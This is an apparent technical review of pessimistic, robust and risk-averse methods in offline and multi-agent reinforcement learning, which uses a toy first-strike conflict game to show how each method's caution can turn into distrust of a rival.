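*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) classes an action as known if the method can guarantee that the model is accurate for it, and as unknown otherwise. In the simulation, an unknown action leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and loses a fixed amount at every step. Suppose attacking is unknown, the loss is 4 points per year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. A single attack then leads to a loss of 36 points in later years, so the agent never attacks. If the record contains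 no cases of holding, the same rule applies to holding.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a softer penalty, subtracting λ times the model's estimated uncertainty from each reward. An uncertain action therefore lowers the reward only for that step, and the agent can then return to states and actions where the model is more certain. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as any other policy would, minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty that the other policy would encounter in the model. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's error.

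An agent with a penalty of this kind can still do things that past agents did not. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task also rewarded jumping. MOPO scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 1,070 for the best rival method that didn't use a model. In a conflict, an agent like this could launch an attack that nobody had tried if its model predicted a gain large enough to outweigh the penalty.

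The effect on conflict also depends on which kind of uncertainty the designer measures. An agent may be uncertain because it has little data (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the outcome is unpredictable however much data it has (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Yu and colleagues intended MOPO's penalty to include both. In practice, they use the largest standard deviation that any of several models predicts, which stays above zero when the models agree that an outcome is unpredictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, instead describes the penalty as typically epistemic and based on disagreement between the models.

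A rival's choice is unpredictable in this way. At q = 0.1, the standard deviation of the reward is 2.1 for holding and 0.9 for attacking. If the models have learned these figures correctly, MOPO scores holding at 2.3 − 2.1λ and attacking at 1.7 − 0.9λ, so the agent attacks once λ exceeds 0.5. More data would not change this, whereas a purely epistemic penalty would disappear with enough data and the agent would hold. Yu and colleagues say that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees but is accurate enough to work well in practice. They tested it on single robots, where a wide spread of outcomes mostly reflects a poor model rather than another agent's choices.

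A penalty meant to discourage unknown actions can encourage them if the agent expects something worse otherwise. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts MOReL's design so that an unknown action ends the simulation, with later rewards of zero instead of a continuing loss. Zero is a bad result for an agent that expects to gain. But if the agent is losing 1 point a year in a war, continuing the war is worth −10 with the same discounting, so an unknown action looks better.

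### An adversary that chooses what happens next

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) contrasts its method with MOPO and MOReL, which it describes as changing only the rewards. (MOReL does add transitions to HALT, but HALT is not something a rival could do.) RAMBO changes the probabilities of real events. It first fits a model to the recorded data, then alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to reduce the policy's return. Each adjustment makes worse-than-expected outcomes more likely, while a second requirement keeps the model close to the data. Where there is little data, that requirement barely limits how far the model can be adjusted against the agent.

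Formally, the limit applies to the squared change in the model's probabilities, averaged over the recorded choices. In the conflict game, suppose the limit is 0.01, the best-fitting q is 0.1, and only the chance that the rival attacks can change. If the agent always holds, q can rise by up to √(0.01/share of holds), and if it always attacks, by up to √(0.01/share of attacks).

| Attacks as a share of recorded choices | Worst q if I hold | Worst q if I attack | Value of holding | Value of attacking |
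|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| **50%** | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| **95%** | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 1.39 |

Like CQL's penalty, RAMBO's favours the actions past agents took most often, but its caution takes the form of a forecast about the rival. With the warlike record, the agent's model predicts a 55 percent chance that the rival will attack if the agent holds, even though the rival attacked only a tenth of the time. This is opponent pessimism by the definition used here, although it comes from a lack of experience with holding.

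The same increase in q also lowers the value of holding by more than twice as much as it lowers the value of attacking. With equal coverage, holding leads by only 0.03 in the table, compared with 0.6 at the honest estimate, and a slightly looser limit would make the agent attack.

Rigter and colleagues report that RAMBO outperformed the leading methods on standard offline benchmarks and that adversarial training was crucial to its results. They also show that, with high probability, the true return is at least as high as in the worst permitted model. The 2025 paper *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* also treats training as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither adversary has interests of its own, unlike a real rival, which might prefer peace.

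### Risk aversion as a belief about the rival

An agent can arrive at the same distrust without planning for any adversary. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average. One standard rule, *entropic* risk aversion, values an uncertain payoff X at

−(1/β) × log(average of e^(−βX))

β is the degree of risk aversion. As it approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average. As it grows, bad payoffs count for more.

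The same number has a second description. It is the lowest value, over all alternative sets of probabilities, of

(average payoff under the alternative) + (1/β) × (KL divergence of the alternative from the honest probabilities)

To see why, let p be the honest probability of a payoff x, and p′ its alternative probability. At the minimum, x + (1/β) log(p′/p) must be the same for every outcome, because otherwise shifting some probability between outcomes would lower the total. So p′ is proportional to p × e^(−βx), and the ratio p′/p is larger for worse outcomes. Substituting p′ back into the total gives the first formula.

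A risk-averse agent acts as if it expected bad outcomes more often than the evidence suggests, and then corrected its estimate of returns for how far those expectations depart from the evidence. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends this relationship to problems with many steps, using the general result for *convex risk measures*, which are rules for measuring risk under which better payoffs never count as riskier and mixing gambles never adds risk. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, credits Osogami with exploring the equivalence for exponential utility in 2012.

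In the conflict game, take β = 0.5 and q = 0.1. For holding, the average of e^(−βX) is

0.9 × e^(−1.5) + 0.1 × e^2 ≈ 0.201 + 0.739 = 0.940

Holding is therefore worth about 0.12, down from 2.3. For attacking, the average is 0.331 + 0.165 = 0.496, and the value is about 1.40, down from 1.7, so the agent attacks first. It evaluates holding as if the chance of an attack were 0.739/0.940, or about 79 percent, although its actual estimate is still 10 percent.

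| Risk aversion β | Value of holding | Value of attacking | Implied chance of attack if I hold | Implied chance of attack if I attack | Attacks if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.30 | 1.70 | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| **0.1** | 2.03 | 1.66 | 18% | 13% | 0.17 |
| **0.2** | 1.67 | 1.60 | 31% | 17% | 0.11 |
| **0.5** | 0.12 | 1.40 | 79% | 33% | 0.025 |
| **1** | −1.71 | 0.93 | 99% | 69% | 0.002 |

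Risk aversion of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 2.18 on holding (k) and 0.30 on attacking (b). Only the difference between the penalties matters, and here it is 1.88, well above the 0.6 needed to make the agent attack. The same caution therefore counts as pessimism about the agent's own actions or about the rival, depending on which of the two equivalent formulas one reads.

Entropic risk aversion differs from a weight g in two ways. It multiplies the honest probabilities, so it can't create a danger where the agent sees none. At q = 0, the agent holds at any β, while an agent with g above 1/4 attacks. The implied chance that the rival attacks also depends on the agent's own action. It is 79 percent if the agent holds and 33 percent if the agent attacks, as though the rival could see the choice and exploit restraint. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision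 Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, formulate robust control this way, as a Stackelberg game against nature, which moves second. They identify cases in which solving the game amounts to minimizing a risk measure.

The effect grows with the stakes. If every payoff in the conflict game were a tenth as large, an agent with β = 0.5 would attack only if q exceeded 0.21, so it would hold at q = 0.1. A fixed g would give the same choice at both scales. A designer who tested the risk-averse agent in a low-stakes simulation might conclude it was peaceful, then see it attack when the stakes were ten times higher.

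Risk aversion also responds to other sources of uncertainty. So far, the payoff for a lone attack has been exactly 2. Suppose instead that each time the agent attacks, its payoff rises or falls by 3 points with equal probability. The average payoffs don't change, but at β = 0.5 and q = 0.1, attacking is now worth −0.31, less than the 0.12 for holding. The agent holds because its greatest uncertainty is about the payoff of its own attack.

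But a side that waits and is attacked also has to fight. If the same 3 points are at stake in that fight, the value of holding drops to −1.32 and the agent again chooses to attack. An observer who knew only that the agent was risk-averse couldn't predict whether it would attack or hold. That depends on whether uncertainty about the rival makes holding riskier than attacking.

In Chicken, the same risk aversion favours holding, and so does a weight g. With β = 0.5 and q = 0.1, holding has a value of 2.01 and attacking has a value of −1.47, so the agent no longer attacks.

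### A pessimist that can ask for help

The agents so far could only hold or attack. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent with a third choice, letting a mentor act instead. The mentor could be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent considers many *world-models*, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from past events and actions. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. To choose an action, it adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. Cohen and Hutter observe that such an agent seems to believe it has an adversary.

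Before acting, the agent also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case return is zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls toward zero.

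The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, some world-model agrees with reality until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can rule this model out before the event happens. If the model is among those the agent plans for, any action that causes the event has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. As the pessimism level approaches 100 percent, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event approaches zero. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

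If nobody has attacked before, a first strike is an event of this kind. Adding 5 to each payoff in the conflict game and dividing by 8 puts the rewards between 0 and 1. Holding then earns 1 if the rival holds and 0.125 if it attacks, while attacking earns 0.875 and 0.5 in the same two cases. Suppose the agent gives a 90 percent probability to a model in which the rival always holds and 8 percent to one in which it always attacks. Two other models match the first, except that one predicts ruin if the agent attacks and the other predicts ruin if the agent holds in a crisis, which it has also never done. The agent gives these 1.5 percent and 0.5 percent. The table leaves out the random deferrals.

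| Pessimism level | Models the agent plans for | Worst case if it holds | Worst case if it attacks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **85%** | Peaceful rival | 1 | 0.875 | Holds |
| **95%** | Also hostile rival | 0.125 | 0.5 | Attacks |
| **99%** | Also ruin after attacking | 0.125 | 0 | Holds |
| **99.8%** | Also ruin after holding | 0 | 0 | Defers |

As its pessimism increases, the agent first becomes willing to attack and then, at higher levels, refrains. It becomes distrustful before it becomes unwilling to break precedent, because it finds a hostile rival more plausible than a world that ends when it attacks. The theorem guarantees restraint only when pessimism is high enough, and the required level depends on how probable the agent finds the model in which attacking brings ruin.

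The protection also ends if the mentor has attacked even once, because another attack is then no longer unprecedented and the agent's fear of a hostile rival can lead it to attack. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor would never attack, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. But a mentor that attacks occasionally may train an agent that attacks often. In their example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

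Deferring prevents a first strike only if the mentor is calmer than the agent. The mentor may have the same fears, and the theorem puts no limit on what the mentor does. In the model, asking takes no time, but in a real crisis a commander might attack because he believes there is no time to ask. If the rival overruns the border for the first time, the situation is unprecedented whatever the agent does next, so the agent lets the mentor decide whether to retaliate.

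Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealization, and they say that computing its choices is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. Their performance results apply only in the long run. They also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett that found that assuming the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's method avoids this by leaving out the least probable models, but the table shows that the remaining models can still lead to war.

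### When partners look like enemies

The same confusion between the environment and other agents also causes trouble for cooperative learners. Suppose two learners in the conflict game begin by choosing at random. Each sees the other attack half the time, so each learns that holding earns −0.5 and attacking earns 0.5. Both learn to attack, although neither was hostile, because each treated the other's early random choices as a fixed part of the environment.

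In cooperative learning, *relative overgeneralization* occurs when agents settle for a safe but inferior joint choice because the best one does badly when a partner makes mistakes. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work on risk and robustness with several agents has favoured caution, which can keep partners from finding the best solution. Other researchers have tried optimistic methods, which give less weight to bad results that may come from a partner's mistakes. *Hysteretic* Q-learning uses a smaller learning rate when results are worse than expected than when they are better, and *lenient* learners also soften their downward updates.

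In the conflict game, a hysteretic learner whose learning rate for bad surprises is a tenth of its rate for good ones effectively divides the odds of an attack by ten. When the probability of attack, q, is 0.5, it acts as if q were 0.09. It values holding at about 2.36 and attacking at 1.73, so it holds. If its partner learns the same way, both can reach peace. But it also holds against any rival that attacks less than 77 percent of the time. Against a rival that attacks 60 percent of the time, it earns an average of −1.2, while attacking would earn 0.2.

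Zhang and colleagues set out to give such methods a mathematical basis by reversing the duality. A risk-seeking agent values its payoffs at

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βX))

This equals the maximum, over all alternative probabilities, of the average payoff minus the same penalty for departing from the honest probabilities. In their method, the alternative probabilities apply to the agents' own choices, not to the physical environment. Each agent therefore evaluates its actions as if its partners were more likely to choose well. In the conflict game with β = 0.5 and q = 0.5, holding is worth 1.67 and attacking is worth 1.02. The agent that holds acts as if the chance of an attack were 3 percent.

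Optimism of this kind influences which equilibrium the agents reach, but it does not add or remove any equilibria in which each agent always makes the same choice in a given situation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for such deterministic policies, their method can settle at exactly the equilibria of the original game, because fully predictable partners leave no uncertainty to be optimistic about. The agents could therefore still get stuck at an inferior equilibrium if they started close enough to it.

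The first experiment used a small grid in which two agents each controlled one coordinate. The best position was (2,2), but if one agent moved to a neighbouring position, both lost 10. Position (4,4) gave a lower reward but was safer. With exactly calculated values, ordinary learners spent most of their time at (4,4) and optimistic ones at (2,2).

In the second experiment, two agents had to learn from experience to keep a ball centred on a table they tilted together. The results table gives the average final return over ten runs.

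| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic, β = 0.04** | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| **Optimistic, β = 0.01** | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| **Optimistic, β = 0.003** | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| **Hysteretic Q-learning** | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| **Ordinary Q-learning by each agent** | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The most optimistic setting had the highest mean and the smallest spread, but it beat each of the two older methods by only about one and a half standard errors. Ten runs are therefore too few to rule out chance, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The grid is better evidence that optimism can solve relative overgeneralization, though its designers chose payoffs that produce the problem.

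In both experiments, the agents received identical rewards. Zhang and colleagues explain that this keeps their optimism aligned, since each hopes for an outcome that is also good for the other. The conflict game's rewards are not shared in this way, because a lone attack gives one side 2 and the other −4. In Chicken, each side does best by attacking while the other gives way. At q = 0.5, an agent that maximizes its average payoff holds, because holding is worth 1 and attacking −0.5. With risk-seeking of 0.5, attacking is worth 3.62 and holding 1.87, so two optimists would both attack.

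## What changes when the learner treats the other agent as a strategic opponent?

Two optimists in Chicken both attack because each expects the other to back down, which is the choice that suits the attacker best. A learner can instead expect the other agent to make the choice that hurts the learner most. A robust or risk-averse learner can come to expect this without any model of a rival, but some designers build the expectation into the learning rule on purpose.

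Michael Littman's *minimax-Q* (1994) is the standard example. Ordinary Q-learning stores one value for each of the learner's own actions, whereas minimax-Q stores one for each pair of actions, the learner's and the opponent's. After each step, it moves the value of the pair that occurred towards

reward + discount × (value of the next state)

Minimax-Q computes the value of the next state by treating the stored values for that state as a payoff table. The result is the highest expected payoff the learner can guarantee itself, randomizing if that helps, against an opponent that always makes the most harmful reply.

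In the conflict game, the four stored values converge to the true payoffs, and minimax-Q becomes the maximin rule, with g permanently at 1. The learner attacks no matter what its rival has done, and values the situation at −1. If the game repeats every year and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the learner values its future at −10, although lasting peace would be worth 30.

The minimax rule makes sense in zero-sum games, where an opponent that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes mine. The conflict game is not zero-sum, and a rival that expects me to hold does best by holding too. Against such a rival, the minimax learner gets 2 per round instead of 3.

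In *Friend-or-Foe Q-learning* (Littman, 2001), the designer tells the learner whether the other agent is a friend or a foe. A learner facing a foe uses the minimax rule. A learner facing a friend assumes that both agents will choose the actions that are best for the learner. In the conflict game, the best outcome is for both to hold, so two learners with the friend label hold, while two with the foe label attack. Each learner then sees the behaviour that its label led it to expect. In Chicken the labels have the reverse effect, because a learner does best when it attacks and the other gives way. Two "friends" both attack and get −6 each, while two "foes" both hold and get 3 each.

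*M3DDPG*, a 2019 method for neural networks, limits how harmful the imagined opponents can be. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates their value given what every agent does. The method slightly changes the other agents' actions in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest, then trains the actor against the changed actions. In the conflict game, suppose a learner faces a q of 0.1. If this change could raise q by 0.1, the learner would act as if q were 0.2 and hold. If it could raise q by 0.2, the learner would act as if q were 0.3 and attack.

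### Working out who is hostile

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that treating every other agent as a possible enemy makes learners too conservative, since an adversary is unlikely to control all of them. They study teams that share a reward, where one member may malfunction or come under an attacker's control. Engineers call this a *Byzantine failure* when the other members don't know which one has failed or what it will do.

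In this model, each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, that stays the same for a whole episode. A hostile agent tries to minimize the team's reward. Each cooperative agent estimates the probability that each teammate is hostile, updates it during play, and chooses the policy with the highest expected return given those estimates. It still assumes that a hostile agent will reduce the team's reward as much as it can, but it doesn't assume that every teammate is hostile.

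Suppose that in the conflict game a hostile rival attacks 60 percent of the time and a friendly one 5 percent, and that I start with a 40 percent belief that my rival is hostile. Then q is 0.27, and I attack. If the rival holds in the first round, Bayes' rule lowers my belief to 22 percent and q to 0.17, so I hold in the next round. If the rival attacks, my belief rises to 89 percent and q to 0.54. An agent that kept its starting belief would attack in every round.

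Li and colleagues prove that in the long run, a policy that uses updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as one that uses only the starting beliefs. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, but an adversary that acted exactly like an ally until the decisive moment would give the other agents no evidence with which to update their beliefs.

They tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft II battle between four soldiers and three opponents. After training each team, they fixed its policies and trained an adversary to control one member. The method earned close to the maximum reward under attack in all three settings, about as much as a version given the true types. Without an adversary, the method did as well as a standard cooperative one. Over a wider range of disturbances, such as random teammates and noisy observations,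 its average reward was about 6 percent above the baselines in the two simpler settings and 25 percent above in StarCraft.

M3DDPG, the worst-case method, was one of the baselines. In one StarCraft battle, the adversary walked away from the fight and drew two M3DDPG agents after it, leaving a third to face three opponents alone. So training against slightly worse teammates had not taught the M3DDPG agents to ignore a teammate that was clearly working against them. A version of Li and colleagues' own method without beliefs is a closer comparison. Its agents sometimes retreated well, but two of them mistook an advancing adversary for an ally coming to help and left a weak teammate exposed.

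These results concern teams with at most one saboteur. A rival that attacks only because it fears an attack is neither cooperative nor hostile in this sense. An agent that knew only those two types would see the rival attack, conclude that it was hostile and attack in return, which would give the rival a real reason to be afraid. Jervis warned that statesmen can make the same mistake, attributing a rival's actions to its motives rather than its situation.

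### Planning against an opponent with a fixed record

Unlike Li and colleagues' agents, which could practise against their adversaries, an offline learner has to work out what an opponent might do from a record of past games. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration to two-player zero-sum Markov games. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one player tries to maximize the total reward while the other tries to minimize it.

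Like the single-agent version, their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it does the following:

1. It estimates the value of every pair of actions from the recorded rewards and the estimated value of the next state.
2. It subtracts an uncertainty term to get a lower estimate and adds the same term to get an upper one, keeping both within the possible range of rewards.
3. It solves the matrix game made up of the lower estimates, keeps the maximizing player's policy and discards the opponent's.
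4. It solves the game made up of the upper estimates and keeps only the minimizing player's policy.
5. It carries the values of both games back to the step before.

In the simplest case, the uncertainty term is β/√(1 + n), which works like the single-agent term c/√n, but n now counts how often a pair of actions appears in the data. An upper estimate of the reward is pessimistic for the minimizing player, who wants the reward to be low. Each player therefore prepares for an imagined opponent that plays to win, and resolves uncertainty about the reward in that opponent's favor.

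Zhong and colleagues judge the resulting policies by the *duality gap*, which is the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best reply. The gap is zero in a Nash equilibrium. They prove that, with high probability, the gap is at most 4β times the *relative uncertainty*. The relative uncertainty is the largest total uncertainty, before multiplying by β, that can arise when one side follows its equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every game and dataset.

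### How missing data become distrust

Suppose that my payoffs are now as follows and that the other side wants them to be as low as possible.

| | The other holds | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **I attack** | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Holding is better for me by 0.1 whatever the other side does, and attacking is better for the other side by 0.1 whatever I do. So in equilibrium I hold, the other side attacks, and I get 0.5. With full data, the algorithm finds this equilibrium.

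Now suppose the record has many examples of the other three pairs but none in which I held and the other side attacked. The lower estimate for that pair is 0, the bottom of the range. The imagined opponent attacks, because that leaves me with 0 if I hold and 0.4 if I attack. I therefore attack, even though the record has no case of an attack hurting a side that held, and holding would in fact have earned me 0.5.

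A learner that averaged its past rewards would avoid this mistake and hold, because holding had earned 0.6 every time and attacking had earned at most 0.5. The learner here attacks because it gives the missing pair a low score and treats the opponent as free to choose that pair. The designer intended caution about poorly supported values, which is own-value pessimism, but the learner acts as though a rival would exploit the gap in its knowledge.

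More data would remove the distrust. If β = 0.5 and the estimates are otherwise accurate, I hold once I have more than 24 examples of holding under attack, because the penalty on that pair is then below 0.1.

The missing pair has the opposite effect on the other side, whose upper estimate for it is 1. Attacking therefore looks risky, and the other side holds. The algorithm thus recommends that I attack and the other side hold, although each recommendation is based on an opponent who plays quite differently from what the algorithm recommends for that opponent. The duality gap is 0.2, since each side could gain 0.1 by switching.

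The table shows the result for each pair that might be missing.

| Missing from the record | What I do | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Hold | Attack |
| **I hold, the other attacks** | Attack | Hold |
| **Both hold** | Attack 5 times in 6 | Attack |
| **Both attack** | Hold | Hold 5 times in 6 |
| **I attack, the other holds** | Hold | Attack |

I attack at least some of the time when the missing pair includes my holding, and I hold when it includes my attacking. Single-agent methods that penalize rare actions follow the same pattern, except that here it matters which combination of actions is missing. A record could contain thousands of cases of holding and still lead me to attack, if the other agent didn't attack in any of them.

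### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

In the table, only one gap in the record leaves both sides' choices unchanged, the absence of cases in which I attack and the other side holds. Neither side plays its equilibrium action in that pair. If the record instead lacks either the cases in which both hold or those in which both attack, one side's choice changes, even though the record contains the equilibrium. In each of those pairs, exactly one side departs from the equilibrium.

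The general condition is *unilateral coverage*, which requires the data to cover whatever could happen when one side follows its equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, describe it as a cross in the payoff table, centred on the equilibrium. A single agent needs good data only on the best policy. In an equilibrium, however, neither side can gain by deviating, and a learner cannot check this without data on deviations.

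Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that a better algorithm would not remove this requirement. Their proof uses two games that differ in only one payoff. The first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one.

| | Second player goes left | Second player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player goes up** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **First player goes down** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

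The equilibrium is up and left if the unknown payoff is 0, and down and right if it is 1. Data on the other three action pairs fits both games equally well, no matter how much of it there is. So any policies an algorithm recommends will have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough for every game, and they give a pessimistic algorithm that succeeds under unilateral coverage. Zhong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using two larger games. Their record contains the equilibrium of each game, each with a reward of 0, so a learner can't tell which game it is in.

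A learner can't confirm from a peaceful history that peace is an equilibrium, because it needs to know what each side would have earned by attacking alone, and the history contains no attacks. Simulations could supply the missing cases, but the conclusion would then depend on the assumptions built into the simulator about how well a surprise attack works.

### Confirming an equilibrium when interests are mixed

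Most conflicts are not zero-sum, so a learner can't assume that whatever helps one side hurts the other. Zhang and colleagues' method covers games with any number of players and any mix of interests. For each candidate set of policies, it estimates how much the most tempted player could gain by deviating:

(highest plausible value of deviating) − (lowest plausible value of staying)

It then recommends the candidate with the smallest such gap. A value is plausible if it comes from a value function that fits the record well enough. The learner is pessimistic about the policies it is considering and optimistic about the alternatives, because overestimating the former or underestimating the latter could make an unstable arrangement look stable.

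This has an odd consequence in the original conflict game, where both mutual peace and mutual war are equilibria. Suppose the plausible range for each payoff extends 1/√n on either side of its true value, where n is the number of times that pair of actions appears in the record. For simplicity, suppose also that the only policies are to always hold or always attack. The comparison includes keeping the same policy, so a candidate's gap is at least the width of its own range.

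| Record of 100 rounds | Estimated gap for peace | Estimated gap for war | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **81 peace, 9 lone attacks by each side, 1 war** | 0.22 | 2.00 | Peace |
| **25 of each pair of actions** | 0.40 | 0.40 | Either |
| **1 peace, 9 lone attacks by each side, 81 wars** | 2.00 | 0.22 | War |

With the warlike record, the learner recommends war because it is more certain that war is stable than that peace is. Yet its lowest plausible value for peace, 2, is higher than its highest plausible value for war, about −0.9. The rule measures whether anyone would want to deviate, not how well the players do. A designer who wanted peace would need to add a preference for equilibria that are good for both sides.

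Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner sometimes needs less than unilateral coverage. It needs good data on the most tempting deviation, but only enough data on the others to rule them out. With nine lone attacks in the peaceful record, the highest plausible value of a lone attack is 2.33, well below the lowest plausible value of peace, 2.89, so a more precise estimate would not change the recommendation. In the worst case, their condition is the same as unilateral coverage. Their results concern how much data a learner needs and leave open whether a fast algorithm exists for some types of equilibrium.

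### A test in a bargaining game

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) turns similar ideas into a working algorithm called COffeE-PSRO. It builds on Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method that expands a set of strategies in rounds. In each round, PSRO chooses a mixture of the strategies in the set, trains a new strategy to do well against that mixture, and adds the new strategy to the set.

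PSRO normally needs a simulator. COffeE-PSRO replaces it with several neural networks trained on recorded games, and it is cautious in three ways:

- It subtracts a penalty from a strategy's rewards when the networks disagree about them, much as MOPO does for a single agent.
- In some training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the new strategy learns only to keep the networks' disagreement low. This favours strategies for which the data show how an opponent's various replies would turn out.
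- When it chooses a mixture, it compares the networks' highest estimate for a deviation with their lowest estimate for the current mixture.

The test was a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items. Each player knows only its own values for the items. They take turns making offers, and if they don't agree within ten turns, both get nothing. Nguyen and Wellman used six datasets of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games, played either at random or with a mixture of five equilibrium strategies. They measured *regret*, which is how much a player could gain in the real game by switching to its best reply.

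The table compares COffeE-PSRO with two versions of an earlier method, Offline Equilibrium Finding. The first has no pessimism, and the second mixes its solution with a policy that imitates the record. Each number is an average over ten trials, and all three methods used the cautious rule to choose their final mixture.

| Dataset | COffeE-PSRO | No pessimism | Partial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
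| **500 games, equilibrium play** | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| **500 games, random play** | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| **1,000 games, equilibrium play** | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| **1,000 games, random play** | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| **2,000 games, equilibrium play** | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |
| **2,000 games, random play** | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |

COffeE-PSRO had the lowest regret of the three on four of the six datasets. Its advantage over the version without pessimism was statistically significant at the 0.05 level only for random play, which gives a learner less information about good strategies. With 500 random games, imitation did slightly better. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that this dataset was too sparse for the algorithm to identify where caution was needed.

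Imitation did worst on all three datasets of equilibrium play, because a mixture of equilibria is not necessarily an equilibrium. In the conflict game, for example, suppose half of the recorded rounds are mutual peace and half are mutual war. Both are equilibria, but if two imitators each attack independently half of the time, often only one of them will attack. Each earns 0 on average, and either could earn 0.5 by always attacking.

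More caution sometimes made results worse. On the dataset of 1,000 random games, increasing the penalty weight from 4 to 6 raised regret from 2.12 to 3.75. Stronger penalties made the estimated payoffs more accurate but kept the algorithm from finding valuable strategies.

This evidence comes from one game, and Nguyen and Wellman note that the same settings may not work in others. They also chose the settings using one of the six datasets in the table. Low regret also does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual attack has zero regret in the conflict game, and two players who refuse every offer in a bargaining game can both have zero regret.

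### Replacing penalties with a reference policy

Three papers from 2026 argue that learners in games may not need explicit pessimism. They use the KL penalty from single-agent methods to keep each player's policy close to a fixed reference policy, instead of lowering uncertain values. They multiply the penalty by 1/η, so a smaller η keeps the policy closer to the reference. Developers use a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its starting version when they train it on human preferences.

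Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, present what they believe is the first guarantee of this kind for two-player zero-sum games. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the approach to games with many steps. Their algorithm estimates values from recorded games without subtracting anything for uncertainty, then solves for the equilibrium with the KL penalties included. They report that its duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of games. For earlier pessimistic methods, the rate was 1/√n. Quadrupling the data would cut the bound on the gap to a quarter of its size at the new rate, but only to half at the old one.

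The two rates measure different things, though, because the faster one is for the distance from an equilibrium of the game with KL penalties, which need not be an equilibrium of the original game. The approach removes the pessimism penalties but still requires data on deviations (unilateral coverage).

In the missing-pair example, a reference policy can prevent the learner's attack. Suppose the learner still estimates 0 for holding under attack, η = 1, and its reference policy holds 95 percent of the time. Even if the learner is sure that the other side will attack, it attacks only about 7 percent of the time. But as with a single agent, a reference policy that mostly attacks would keep the learner attacking. The learner's choice now depends mostly on the reference policy and little on its distrust of the opponent.

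There is also a difficulty with the theorem for games with many steps. Chen and colleagues require η to be small relative to the number of steps H and to α, the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. As printed, their condition simplifies to

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference policy ever randomizes, α is at most one half and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails. A reference policy that never randomizes can satisfy the condition, but the learner can't depart from it, because the KL penalty rules out any action the reference never takes. The proof may not need such a strict condition, but as stated the theorem doesn't cover the cases of interest.

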